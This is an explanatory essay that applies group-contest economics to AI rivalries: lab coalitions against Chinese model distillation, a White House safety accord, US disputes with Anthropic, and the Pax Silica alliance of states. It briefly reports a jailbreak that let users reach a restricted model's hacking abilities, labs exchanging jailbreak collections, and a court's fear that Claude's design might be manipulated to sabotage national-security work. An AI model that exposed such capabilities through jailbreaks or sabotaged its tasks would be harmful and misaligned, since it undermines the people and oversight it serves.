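# Competing AI coalitions as group contests: laboratories, states and teams of agents

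## What is a group contest, and what does it predict?

A group contest is a game in which rival sides, each with several members, spend resources to win a prize. Each member chooses how much to spend, the members' combined spending sets their side's chance of winning, and nobody gets back what they spent. Economists use the model to study wars, elections, lobbying and bonus schemes that set one team of workers against another. It grew out of research on rent-seeking by Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger from the late 1960s on. Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing something.

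Rivalry over artificial intelligence has produced coalitions that resemble the sides in a group contest. Laboratories ally with governments, states run national AI programmes and form blocs around them, and researchers train teams of AI agents to beat other teams. If these are group contests, existing theory bears on how much the sides will spend against each other, which members will pay, and how much of the prize will remain after that spending. The comparison is misleading if they are not, so it helps to know where these coalitions differ from group contests.

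### The elements of a contest

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón describes contestants as fighting over who will own something, by arming, hiring lawyers or bribing officials, rather than trading what they already own. He defines a contest by its contenders, the actions open to them, the prize, the cost of each action, and a contest success function, which turns everyone's actions into chances of winning. In a group contest, the chances depend on what each side achieves as a whole, but each member bears the cost of its own contribution.

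Effort, or conflict spending, here means only the resources that contestants use to win the prize and do not recover, whether they win or lose. A lobbyist's fee counts in full, but a factory that keeps earning money after its owner loses the contest counts only in part, if at all.

The usual success function is Tullock's. Write X for the total effort of one side and Y for the total effort of the other. The first side then wins with probability

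X / (X + Y)

so that a side's chance equals its share of all the effort spent. A side that supplies 60% of the effort wins 60% of the time, and if nobody spends anything the outcome is a coin toss. A more general version raises both efforts to a power r before comparing them. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, a review of the experimental literature, describes r as the sensitivity of the outcome to relative performance. At r = 0 effort makes no difference. At r = 1 the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort buys a ticket, and as r grows without limit it turns into an auction that the higher spender wins for certain, with the loser paying too. The power form remains the standard one: *Dividing the Spoils* (2026), which treats the way a team divides its prize as a strategic choice, takes it as the leading example and calls it "canonical". There, r must not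 exceed 1 if each battle is to have a single equilibrium with both players active. The calculations below use r = 1.

The formula has some justification besides convenience. Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996, as Corchón recounts, that the power form follows from a handful of assumptions. Any positive effort gives some chance of winning, and more effort raises one's own chance and lowers everyone else's. The chances depend on how much effort each contender makes, not on who the contenders are, and the efforts of those who stay out have no effect. When a contender drops out, the chances of the remaining ones keep their old proportions. Changing the unit in which effort is measured leaves the chances unchanged. Corchón finds the assumption about dropping out debatable. In a football league, whether one team finishes above another can depend on how each fares against a third, so removing the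 third team can change the odds between the first two. This objection applies only when there are at least three contenders, so it does not affect a two-sided contest but would matter in a race with a third bloc. The formula also suits money and computer chips better than talent, because, as Corchón remarks, the assumption about units is harder to interpret when effort means attention or quality of work.

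### The baseline, step by step

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two sides have three members each and compete for a prize worth 90. The winning side splits the prize equally, and each member cares only about its own payoff.

Call the prize V and the number of members on each side n. Each member then has a stake of V/n in victory, here 30. If a member contributes x to its side's total X, its expected payoff is

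(V/n) · X / (X + Y) − x

One more unit of effort costs the member 1 and raises its side's chance of winning by Y / (X + Y)². The member gains by adding effort as long as its stake times that increase is worth more than 1, and stops where the two are equal:

(V/n) · Y / (X + Y)² = 1

Members of the rival side stop at the same condition with X and Y exchanged. Both conditions can hold together only if X = Y. Putting X in place of Y gives (V/n) · X / (4X²) = 1, and therefore

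X = V / (4n)

The two sides together spend V/(2n). With V = 90 and n = 3, that is 15 in all, or 7.5 a side. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by changing only its own effort.

If each side instead acts as a single player that receives the whole prize and pays all its side's costs, the same algebra with n = 1 gives spending of V/4 per side, which agrees with Corchón's formula for two individual contestants. In the example, each side spends 22.5, for a total of V/2 = 45. Economists use the term "dissipation" for total spending as a share of the prize. Here it is one sixth when the members decide separately and one half when each side decides as a unit.

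Free riding accounts for the whole difference. A member free rides when it contributes little effort but gains from the effort of others on its side. At the equilibrium of 7.5 units of effort a side, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by one thirtieth. That increase is worth a thirtieth of 90, or 3, to the side as a whole. The member who contributes the extra unit receives only a third of the benefit, worth exactly 1, so it has no reason to contribute more. It ignores the other two thirds, which go to its fellow members. Members who gave some weight to those gains would contribute an amount between the two results.

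The condition fixes the side's total contribution but not how its members divide it. All three may contribute 2.5 each, or one may contribute the entire 7.5 while the others contribute nothing. In the second case, the contributor expects a net gain of 7.5 and its two allies expect 15 each. Sheremeta notes that, for experiments of this type, theory allows all but one member of a group to free ride.

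Free riding looks like failure to the side it happens on, but it saves resources for the two sides together, because equal efforts cancel out. Each side has an even chance of winning 90 whether both spend 7.5 or both spend 22.5, so each expects to come out with 37.5 in the first case and 22.5 in the second. Tullock offered free riding within interest groups as one explanation for why the losses from lobbying seemed smaller than the value of the privileges at stake would suggest. *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, a working paper on that puzzle, supports both this explanation and his other one, that voters hold politicians to account.

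A side's spending depends on one member's stake. If victory is a public good for the side, every member enjoys it in full without leaving less for the others, so each member's stake no longer shrinks as the side grows. The side then spends a quarter of that stake whatever its size, even though victory may be worth far more to all its members combined. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* contains the related result that total spending on such prizes stays below the average stake of the individual contenders. The running example is consistent with this bound, since total spending is 15 and each member's stake is 30.

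### Stakes, shares and the combining of effort

Members of the same side may value victory differently, as they do in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025). When the members who want to win are the active ones, only the member with the highest stake on each side exerts any effort, and the rest free ride. Suppose the members of each side in the example have stakes of 45, 30 and 15 instead of 30 each. The first member contributes 11.25 units of effort, a quarter of its stake. At that level, another unit of effort would be worth only two thirds of a unit to the second member, so it contributes nothing. The first member then nets 11.25, less than the second member's 15. The paper also allows for members who would be harmed by their own side's victory, such as residents of a city bidding for an airport who dread the noise. For some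 values of the stakes, these members become the active ones, and the one with the most to lose works to defeat its own side.

The rule for sharing the prize can matter more than any of this. Suppose the winning side divides the prize in proportion to what each member contributed. Members then compete with their allies for shares as well as with the other side for victory, and the game becomes a lottery among six individuals. Each spends 12.5, for a total of 75, well above what two perfectly united sides would spend.

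| How each side works (V = 90) | Spending per side | Total spending | Dissipation | Expected net gain per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, equal stakes | 7.5 | 15 | 17% | 37.5 |
| Three members, stakes of 45, 30 and 15 | 11.25 | 22.5 | 25% | 33.75 |
| One player | 22.5 | 45 | 50% | 22.5 |
| Three members, shares in proportion to effort | 37.5 | 75 | 83% | 7.5 |

All these figures are based on the assumption that a side's strength is the sum of its members' efforts, as in the model that goes back to Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*. Two other rules are common. Under the weakest-link rule, a side is only as strong as its least active member, which suits tasks such as guarding a secret that any one ally could leak. A member who cuts back then weakens the whole side, so free riding is no longer attractive. In the example, any common level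 of spending from zero to 7.5 per member is an equilibrium, so each side may spend anywhere from nothing to 22.5, depending on what the members expect of one another. Under the best-shot rule, only the strongest contribution counts. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, give the example of a property developer who invites proposals from several firms, each of which selects its best one internally and submits it. Here one member per side can spend 7.5 while the others spend nothing, because a second member's hard work would only duplicate the first's.

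Free riding also changes the effect of information. Boosey and his co-authors model a best-shot contest that the strongest side wins for certain, in which people first decide whether to take part and then how much to invest. Telling entrants who else has entered and how much each values the prize lowers expected investment when individuals compete. In a contest between groups, telling entrants this only about their own allies raises expected investment. Members can then work out which of them should invest for the group, whereas without the information each might hold back in the hope that an ally values the prize more.

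### What happens when people play the game

Researchers test these predictions mainly in laboratory experiments. Sheremeta explains that outside the laboratory, researchers usually observe performance, which depends on ability and luck as well as effort. In the laboratory, each participant receives a sum of money and chooses how much of it to spend on the group's chances, so researchers can observe effort directly.

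Almost all the group-contest experiments in Sheremeta's review found that people spent more than the equilibrium amount. In two of the clearest, groups of four competed against groups of four, with each group's efforts added together and the winner picked by lottery. Spending rose as high as five times the prediction, with very little free riding. Sheremeta puts the prediction at v/4 for each group and describes the prize v as split among the winners. That figure fits the algebra above only if each winner receives v, since dividing v among four would give v/16. One of the two experiments, reported in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010), does appear to use a fixed reward for each winner, because according to its abstract equilibrium spending does not depend on group size.

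Individuals also spend more than the equilibrium level in contests. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, surveyed contests between individuals and found median spending 72% above equilibrium. The later review gives the sample as 30 experiments and mentions several studies in which participants lost money on average. Abbink and colleagues found that groups spent substantially more than individuals, with both above equilibrium, and that letting group members punish one another raised spending further, up to nine times the equilibrium level by Sheremeta's account. The review gives only upper figures like this for groups, with no median, so they should not be read as typical. In the running example, spending at five times the equilibrium level would raise the total from 15 to 75, and spending at nine times would raise it to 135, one and a half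 times the prize.

People also respond to their rivals differently than the theory predicts. In the model, heavy spending by one side should discourage the other. In the running example, a side whose opponent spends 30 or more does best to spend nothing. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same pairs of contestants met over 20 rounds. When a rival's effort was so high that a contestant's best response was close to zero, contestants kept spending. Their effort was further from the best response in these cases than when the rival's effort was near the equilibrium range of 13 to 15. If coalitions behave like these contestants, a large lead will not reduce spending in a race, although the theory suggests it should.

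Sheremeta gives three kinds of explanation. People may be too competitive, because they enjoy winning, make mistakes, or care more about finishing ahead of the other party than about how much they earn. They may instead be too cooperative. In many public goods experiments, participants contribute more than self-interest would justify, out of altruism or a sense of fairness. On this explanation, people in a contest are generous in the same way, but only towards their own group. The third explanation combines the first two. People may be kind to insiders and hostile to outsiders, which evolutionary biologists call parochial altruism. Social psychology offers a related idea, that people with a strong group identity distinguish less between their own welfare and the group's.

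None of the three explanations is settled. Competitiveness between individuals probably cannot explain everything, because the excess is much larger between groups. Most studies find altruism towards insiders, but fewer find hostility to outsiders, and Sheremeta cites a broad review that judged the evidence for parochial altruism to be mixed. Which explanation is right matters for AI coalitions, because a firm's board or a ministry may not share a student's pleasure in winning a laboratory game, and software agents' motives depend on their training. If the excess comes from human feelings about insiders and outsiders, it may not appear among these organisations or agents.

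The theory predicts the direction of effects better than the amounts people spend. In the experiments, as in the model, people spend more when the winning group rewards members in proportion to effort than when it splits the prize equally. Members with more at stake also spend more, while those with less at stake free ride. As in the example with unequal stakes, the members with more at stake sometimes earn less than the others. In Sheremeta's own comparison of the three ways of combining efforts, group effort was highest when efforts were added together, and free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule.

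Group size is the exception. The economist Mancur Olson argued long ago that small groups should beat large ones because large ones suffer more from free riding. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, a group of three competed against a group of five for a prize that the winners would split equally. The predicted efforts were 7.8 for each member of the smaller group and 2.8 for each member of the larger, or totals of 23.4 and 14, which would give the smaller group about a 63% chance of winning. But the larger group won more often, as larger groups did in every experiment on group size in the review, even where theory favoured the smaller side. Members of large groups did hold back somewhat in several studies, but not enough to cancel the advantage of numbers.

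In the abstract of the review's journal version, *Behavior in Group Contests* (2018), Sheremeta wrote that "most" studies found overspending, instead of almost all, and added that behaviour varied significantly both within and between groups. The baseline of V/(2n) is therefore safer for comparing arrangements than for forecasting what any particular coalition will spend.

### Five conditions of fit

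For the group-contest model to describe a real rivalry, the rivalry has to meet five conditions.

1. There are identifiable sides. An observer can tell which coalition each member belongs to, and a member's effort helps that coalition against the other. A collection of firms that all compete with one another is a contest between individuals, even if they happen to share a nationality.

2. Effort is costly, and it is lost. The resources that a member puts into winning must be gone afterwards, whatever the result. Investment that pays for itself through ordinary sales does not count as conflict spending, however large it is and however competitive the motive behind it.

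3. The members' efforts combine into the side's chance of winning. They may do so by any of the three rules above, but one ally's work has to affect the prospects of the others. Where it does not, the members merely have an opponent in common.

4. One side wins the prize at the other side's expense. There must be something that the winner gets and the loser goes without, and V measures that difference. If both sides can have most of what they want, V is small even when the technology at issue is enormously valuable (prizes that grow with effort, or that the loser partly shares, need a different calculation).

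5. Members decide for themselves and can free ride. Each must be able to hold back effort and still benefit if its side wins. Where a single authority sets everyone's contribution, the side acts as one player, and the prediction for the running example is a total of 45 instead of 15.

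## Do blocs of AI laboratories and their governments fit the model?

Journalists and officials often describe AI development as a race between an American side and a Chinese one, each made up of a government and its country's laboratories, the companies that build advanced AI models. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of "two AI superpowers" when the governments agreed to hold talks on the technology. The group-contest model fits the American laboratories reasonably well when they act together to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. In most other matters they compete with one another, and the US government spent much of 2026 in conflict with one of them, Anthropic. It is harder to establish whether the Chinese laboratories act as a side, because that depends on how much the state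 pays for and decides.

### Joint defence against model copying

The copying works by distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) distinguishes the technique's many legitimate uses from "adversarial" distillation, which is done on an industrial scale and breaks the terms of service of the teacher's owner. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, warned that the student acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals can then advance faster, and criminals can misuse any copies that their makers release openly.

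By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, while FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a plan the companies announced. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and OpenAI had warned Congress in February that DeepSeek's methods were increasingly sophisticated. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that US authorities estimate adversarial distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in revenue.

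The companies could build on an agreement that the Forum's members had signed in March 2025. Under it, they share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

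This cooperation has much of the structure of a group contest. The members face a common opponent, and they do not recover what they spend on watching for it. A Chinese developer that loses access to one laboratory's model can turn to another's, so the weakest-link rule applies. Each laboratory's best effort therefore depends on how much effort it expects from the others. Sharing warnings may help both by exposing particular copiers and by assuring each laboratory that the others are keeping watch. The rule fits only loosely, though, because the models differ in quality and a copier gains less from a weaker one.

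Because the agreement is voluntary, a laboratory could free ride by reading its rivals' warnings while contributing few of its own. Antitrust law also limits what the three companies can exchange, because they are competitors. FDD describes them as "locked in an intense competition for market share", and Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) called the collaboration unusual. The companies are unsure what antitrust law allows them to tell one another, according to Business Today's (2026) account of the Bloomberg story. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on both antitrust and export-control law.

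The pooled money is also small. Meserole put the Forum's funding for security research and evaluations at more than $10 million since its founding in 2023, while the technology companies whose leaders visited the White House in September 2026 were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. This comparison omits the staff time that laboratories devote to catching copiers, but even with a generous allowance for that, almost all of their spending would fall outside the joint effort.

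### The White House Accord and federal programmes

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. As Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explained, each company undertakes to

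- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems,
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work,
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the whole arrangement.

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, although it does not rule out later legislation. It also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company can choose who examines it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

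These terms concern the safety of each company's own models. They don't commit the American companies to pooling resources or dividing up work, so they don make them a side in a contest with China. An agreement among rivals to take more care could still restrain the competition between them if all of them kept to it, but nobody at the meeting set a common level of effort, and the participants disagreed about whether restraint was needed. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for development to slow or for safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth.

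The list of signatories also complicates the idea of an American bloc. Only four of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the Accord. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive came to the White House but did not sign, while Nvidia and xAI signed without belonging to the Forum. Smaller companies may not belong to either group. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported their discontent after officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in August to discuss regulating advanced models.

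Federal programmes involve more companies but require less of them. In December 2025, representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met officials to discuss the Genesis Mission, an executive order that directs the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). The programme would count as group effort to the extent that companies contributed computing power, data or staff at a loss. If the agencies pay for what they receive, the companies are simply suppliers. The meeting alone does not show which of these applies.

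In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a body drawn from several federal agencies, to help keep the United States ahead. It will consult AI companies among others and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its purpose is explicitly competitive, but consulting the laboratories does not make them contribute.

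### The government's disputes with Anthropic

The US government also has powers that no ordinary ally has. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that let federal officials vet advanced AI systems for up to a month before release if the developers agreed (Newsday, 2026). Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

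The government was concerned about a jailbreak that would let users of Fable, the version intended for the public, reach the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had uncovered only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning had come from Amazon, a fellow member of the Forum.

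The limits lasted 18 days. Officials allowed some approved organisations to use Mythos from 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile restricted its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration approved, but it objected to making such a process permanent.

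In the model's terms, the order could be a cure for free riding. The whole country benefits when a laboratory guards a powerful technology, but the laboratory loses customers, so it may guard too little unless forced. A State Department representative defended the limits in similar terms, telling The National that technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible. But the order treated a British customer, a Chinese customer and a foreign engineer at Anthropic alike, so it did not separate an American side from a Chinese one. Fear of hackers of any nationality explains this equal treatment better than a contest with China does.

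Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with the idea that a laboratory and its government are on the same side. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its model Claude because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. Anthropic challenged both designations. A California court ruled in August that one was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

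The Washington judges' two-to-one ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The case remained open in November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration had asked the full court not to rehear it, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would rehear it.

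In a group contest, a member has no reason to turn away an ally's effort, because the ally does the work and the whole side benefits. But the Pentagon turned away Anthropic's effort. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority accepted the Pentagon's reason, a fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks. If that fear is justified, Claude could weaken the side at a critical moment, and refusing it makes sense. Anthropic's conduct is also hard to fit into the model, since it risked government business to keep its restrictions. Both parties cared about how their side would fight, whereas members in the basic model care only about the prize and their own effort.

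### What is known of the Chinese side

The Chinese state can block the sale of its companies. TAG24 reported that Beijing stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool (an agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own). The veto shows that Beijing considers the separation between the Chinese and American industries worth protecting. It doesn't show who decides how much a Chinese laboratory spends, or whether the laboratories help one another.

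The accusations of copying leave the same questions open. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax may have used similar methods against the same American companies, but each could have done so for its own benefit. FDD considers it likely that "Chinese-linked" operatives were responsible, and the White House has accused Chinese "entities" of theft on an industrial scale. Neither description identifies the state as the organiser. Semafor mentions a commercial motive, which is that Chinese start-ups want more customers overseas. Chinese state media treated the American companies' cooperation as a sign of "anxiety" about China's progress, but supporting the Chinese companies in the press takes the state almost no effort.

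A firm verdict on the Chinese side would require evidence of how much the state funds the laboratories, whether it tells them what to contribute, and how hard they compete with each other for customers, chips and staff. The funding would show who pays for the effort, and strong competition would mean that China, too, has a contest within its own bloc. A blocked sale and a set of foreign accusations do not establish these facts, and an industry under an authoritarian government is not necessarily unified.

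The answer would change what the model predicts. In the running example, suppose that one side's members decide separately, each with a stake of 30, while a single authority runs the other side and values the whole 90. If X is the divided side's effort and Y the united side's, the conditions for equilibrium are

30 · Y / (X + Y)² = 1 and 90 · X / (X + Y)² = 1

Dividing one by the other gives Y = 3X, so X = 5.625 and Y = 16.875. The united side wins three times out of four. Its expected gain is about 50.6, compared with 16.9 for the divided side. If both were divided, each would expect 37.5. So if the Chinese state directed its laboratories as a unit and the American ones remained independent, China would have the advantage in the model even with equal resources. This makes it worth finding out whether the Chinese state does this, which the calculation assumes but does not show.

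### Who decides, who pays and who would gain

American laboratories set their own budgets, which the companies and their investors fund. The government can delay a release, as it did in June, or stop buying from a company, but neither power lets it decide how much a laboratory spends on its next model. Much of the money goes into data centres, which can serve paying customers whether or not the United States stays ahead of China. Only the part of this investment that the companies would not have made without a Chinese rival, and will not earn back, counts as conflict spending.

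Who benefits from winning would depend on the kind of gain. Revenue goes to the company that attracts the customer, and through it to shareholders. Ghaffary and Eastland reported a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Greater national security would benefit everyone in the country, including laboratories that had contributed nothing to it. A laboratory therefore has a much stronger reason to spend on its own products than on the country's position.

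The American laboratories compete for the commercial part of the prize. When a customer moves from Google to OpenAI, the United States as a whole gains nothing, although both companies may have spent heavily to win that customer. The laboratories also compete for the same inputs. A chip that one laboratory installs is unavailable to the others, and an engineer usually works for one employer at a time. According to Nolan's newsletter, Anthropic was hiring a team to design AI chips, which could in time give it a supply that its competitors lack. Such competition among allies can use up a lot of resources, as it did in the running example when members' shares depended on their effort.

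Several American companies are spending enormous sums at once, which also suggests that national victory is not their main motive. If all that mattered was whether the best American model beat the best Chinese one, efforts would combine by the best-shot rule, and in theory one laboratory could do the work while the others waited. The companies are probably pursuing prizes of their own, though this inference is not conclusive, because people in experiments also free ride less than the theory predicts.

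The extent to which one country's gain is the other's loss also varies. When a copied model takes a sale from the original, revenue moves from one to the other, and a military advantage for one side is a disadvantage for the other. But cheap copies may attract customers who would never have paid for the original. The two governments also share some interests. Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

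| Condition of fit | American laboratories and government | Chinese laboratories and government |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable sides | Partly met: nationality is usually clear, but membership changes from one arrangement to another | Partly met: the state guards the boundary, but joint action is unproven |
| Effort is costly and lost | Met for the defence against copying; mostly unmet for investment that earns revenue | Undetermined without facts on who pays and what earns revenue |
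| Efforts combine | Met for the defence against copying; weak for building models | Undetermined |
| One side wins at the other's expense | Partly met: for some sales and for military advantage | Partly met, for the same reasons |
| Members decide and can free ride | Mostly met, though the government can block releases | Undetermined without facts on state direction |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can fairly be called a bloc when they exchange warnings about copying. The word is only a journalist's label for the American industry's whole investment in AI, because each company is building its own models for its own customers. It is also only a label for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as long as nothing is known to connect them except their nationality and the accusations against them.

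## Do national AI programmes and alliances of states fit it?

Governments can also be members of a side. In an alliance of states, each government decides how much money, enforcement and industrial capacity to contribute, and each benefits from what its allies contribute. The main example is Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Its members can easily free ride, as the model requires. But they have committed little beyond what they hope to earn back, and American officials have restricted chip sales to one member as well as to China.

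### Pax Silica's growth and its November declaration

Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that ten countries joined in one week in June. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) listed the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece among those that joined that month.

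On 15 November 2026 all seven founders and three other members, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who convened them, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews.

In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, the signatories say they will together protect sensitive technologies, defined as those whose theft would give hostile actors a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They also resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs and the security of AI itself.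 WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the governments discussed what these groups could deliver within six months. The declaration contains no pledges of money, minimum standards, inspections or penalties. Each government agrees only to cooperate in enforcing its own policies.

It also does not name China. At the launch, the State Department said the coalition was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The department was blunter in a call for grant applications, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), which gave the partnerships' aim as "to outcompete strategic competitors". China's foreign ministry responded to the November signing by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

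### What the members contribute

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, describes the members' different strengths. Japan and South Korea manufacture semiconductors, Australia has critical minerals, and Israel and the United Kingdom specialise in parts of chip design. India has engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals. Singapore is a hub for the region's networks, and the Emirates and Qatar have energy and large state investment funds. These strengths count as effort only where the coalition leads a member to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as giving up a sale or paying for a spare supplier. Japan's chipmaking does not count by itself, because Japan made chips before Pax Silica existed and its companies sell them for profit.

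The coalition's shared funding is small and uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, could not determine from public records how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

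Even the full $250 million would be about 0.5 per cent of the roughly $52 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided for the American semiconductor industry. It is also less than a sixth of the €1.7 billion that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML has invested in the French AI developer Mistral, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The fund would equal 0.125 per cent of just $200 billion of the technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure.

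Helberg has mentioned a much larger sum, saying that a consortium including Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's state investment fund, Temasek, would invest more than $1 trillion. Seo (서), in *‘반도체 동맹’에 돈 쏟는 美…3700억원 투입 ‘팍스 실리카’ 가동*, reports the New York Times' objection that foreign direct investment worldwide was about $1.6 trillion the year before. Seo also describes the plan as an effort to attract investors who manage over $1 trillion in assets, a far more modest claim, since no fund puts everything it owns into one project. In any case, Helberg wants the consortium to invest in ways that are "commercially viable", as Rai quotes him in *GCC wealth funds, SoftBank and Temasek part of US investment consortium*. Investors who expect a return are not engaged in conflict spending, even if a government has steered them towards an ally's mine or factory.

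A project for Panama comes closer. In August the State Department offered up to about $50 million, if funds became available, for a "Silicon Highway". The system would verify where cargo came from and who had handled it, and speed up customs clearance for trusted shippers. Only American organisations could apply. The department did not require anyone else to share the cost, but it hoped other funders would take over after the pilot. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money.

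### The weakest port and the best model

Panama is a sensible place to spend money if supply-chain security follows the weakest-link rule. A smuggler of restricted chips needs only one port with lax inspections, however careful the others are.

In the running example, the members of each side have stakes of 45, 30 and 15. When efforts add up, the first member contributes all 11.25 units, but under the weakest-link rule the member with the smallest stake limits the side's strength. If the rival side is in the same position, that member will contribute at most a quarter of its stake, or 3.75, and the others will match it. At that maximum, the side still spends 11.25 in total, but its strength is only 3.75.

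At that point, one more unit from every member would raise the side's chance of winning by a fifteenth. This would cost the side 3 and gain it 6. However, the member with the lowest stake would gain only 1, which is what its extra unit costs, so it has no reason to add more. Its allies could profitably pay it to do so. The Panama project looks like such a payment, because the United States probably gains more from verified cargo than Panama does. A country can then free ride by delaying tighter inspections until a richer ally offers to pay.

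Groups in laboratory experiments have cooperated without such payments. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, studied groups of three in which one member valued the prize more than the other two. Under the weakest-link rule, all three members contributed similar amounts, at the level that was best for the group. This result seems unlikely to carry over to a coalition of 25 states, where a single lax government could undo the work of the other 24.

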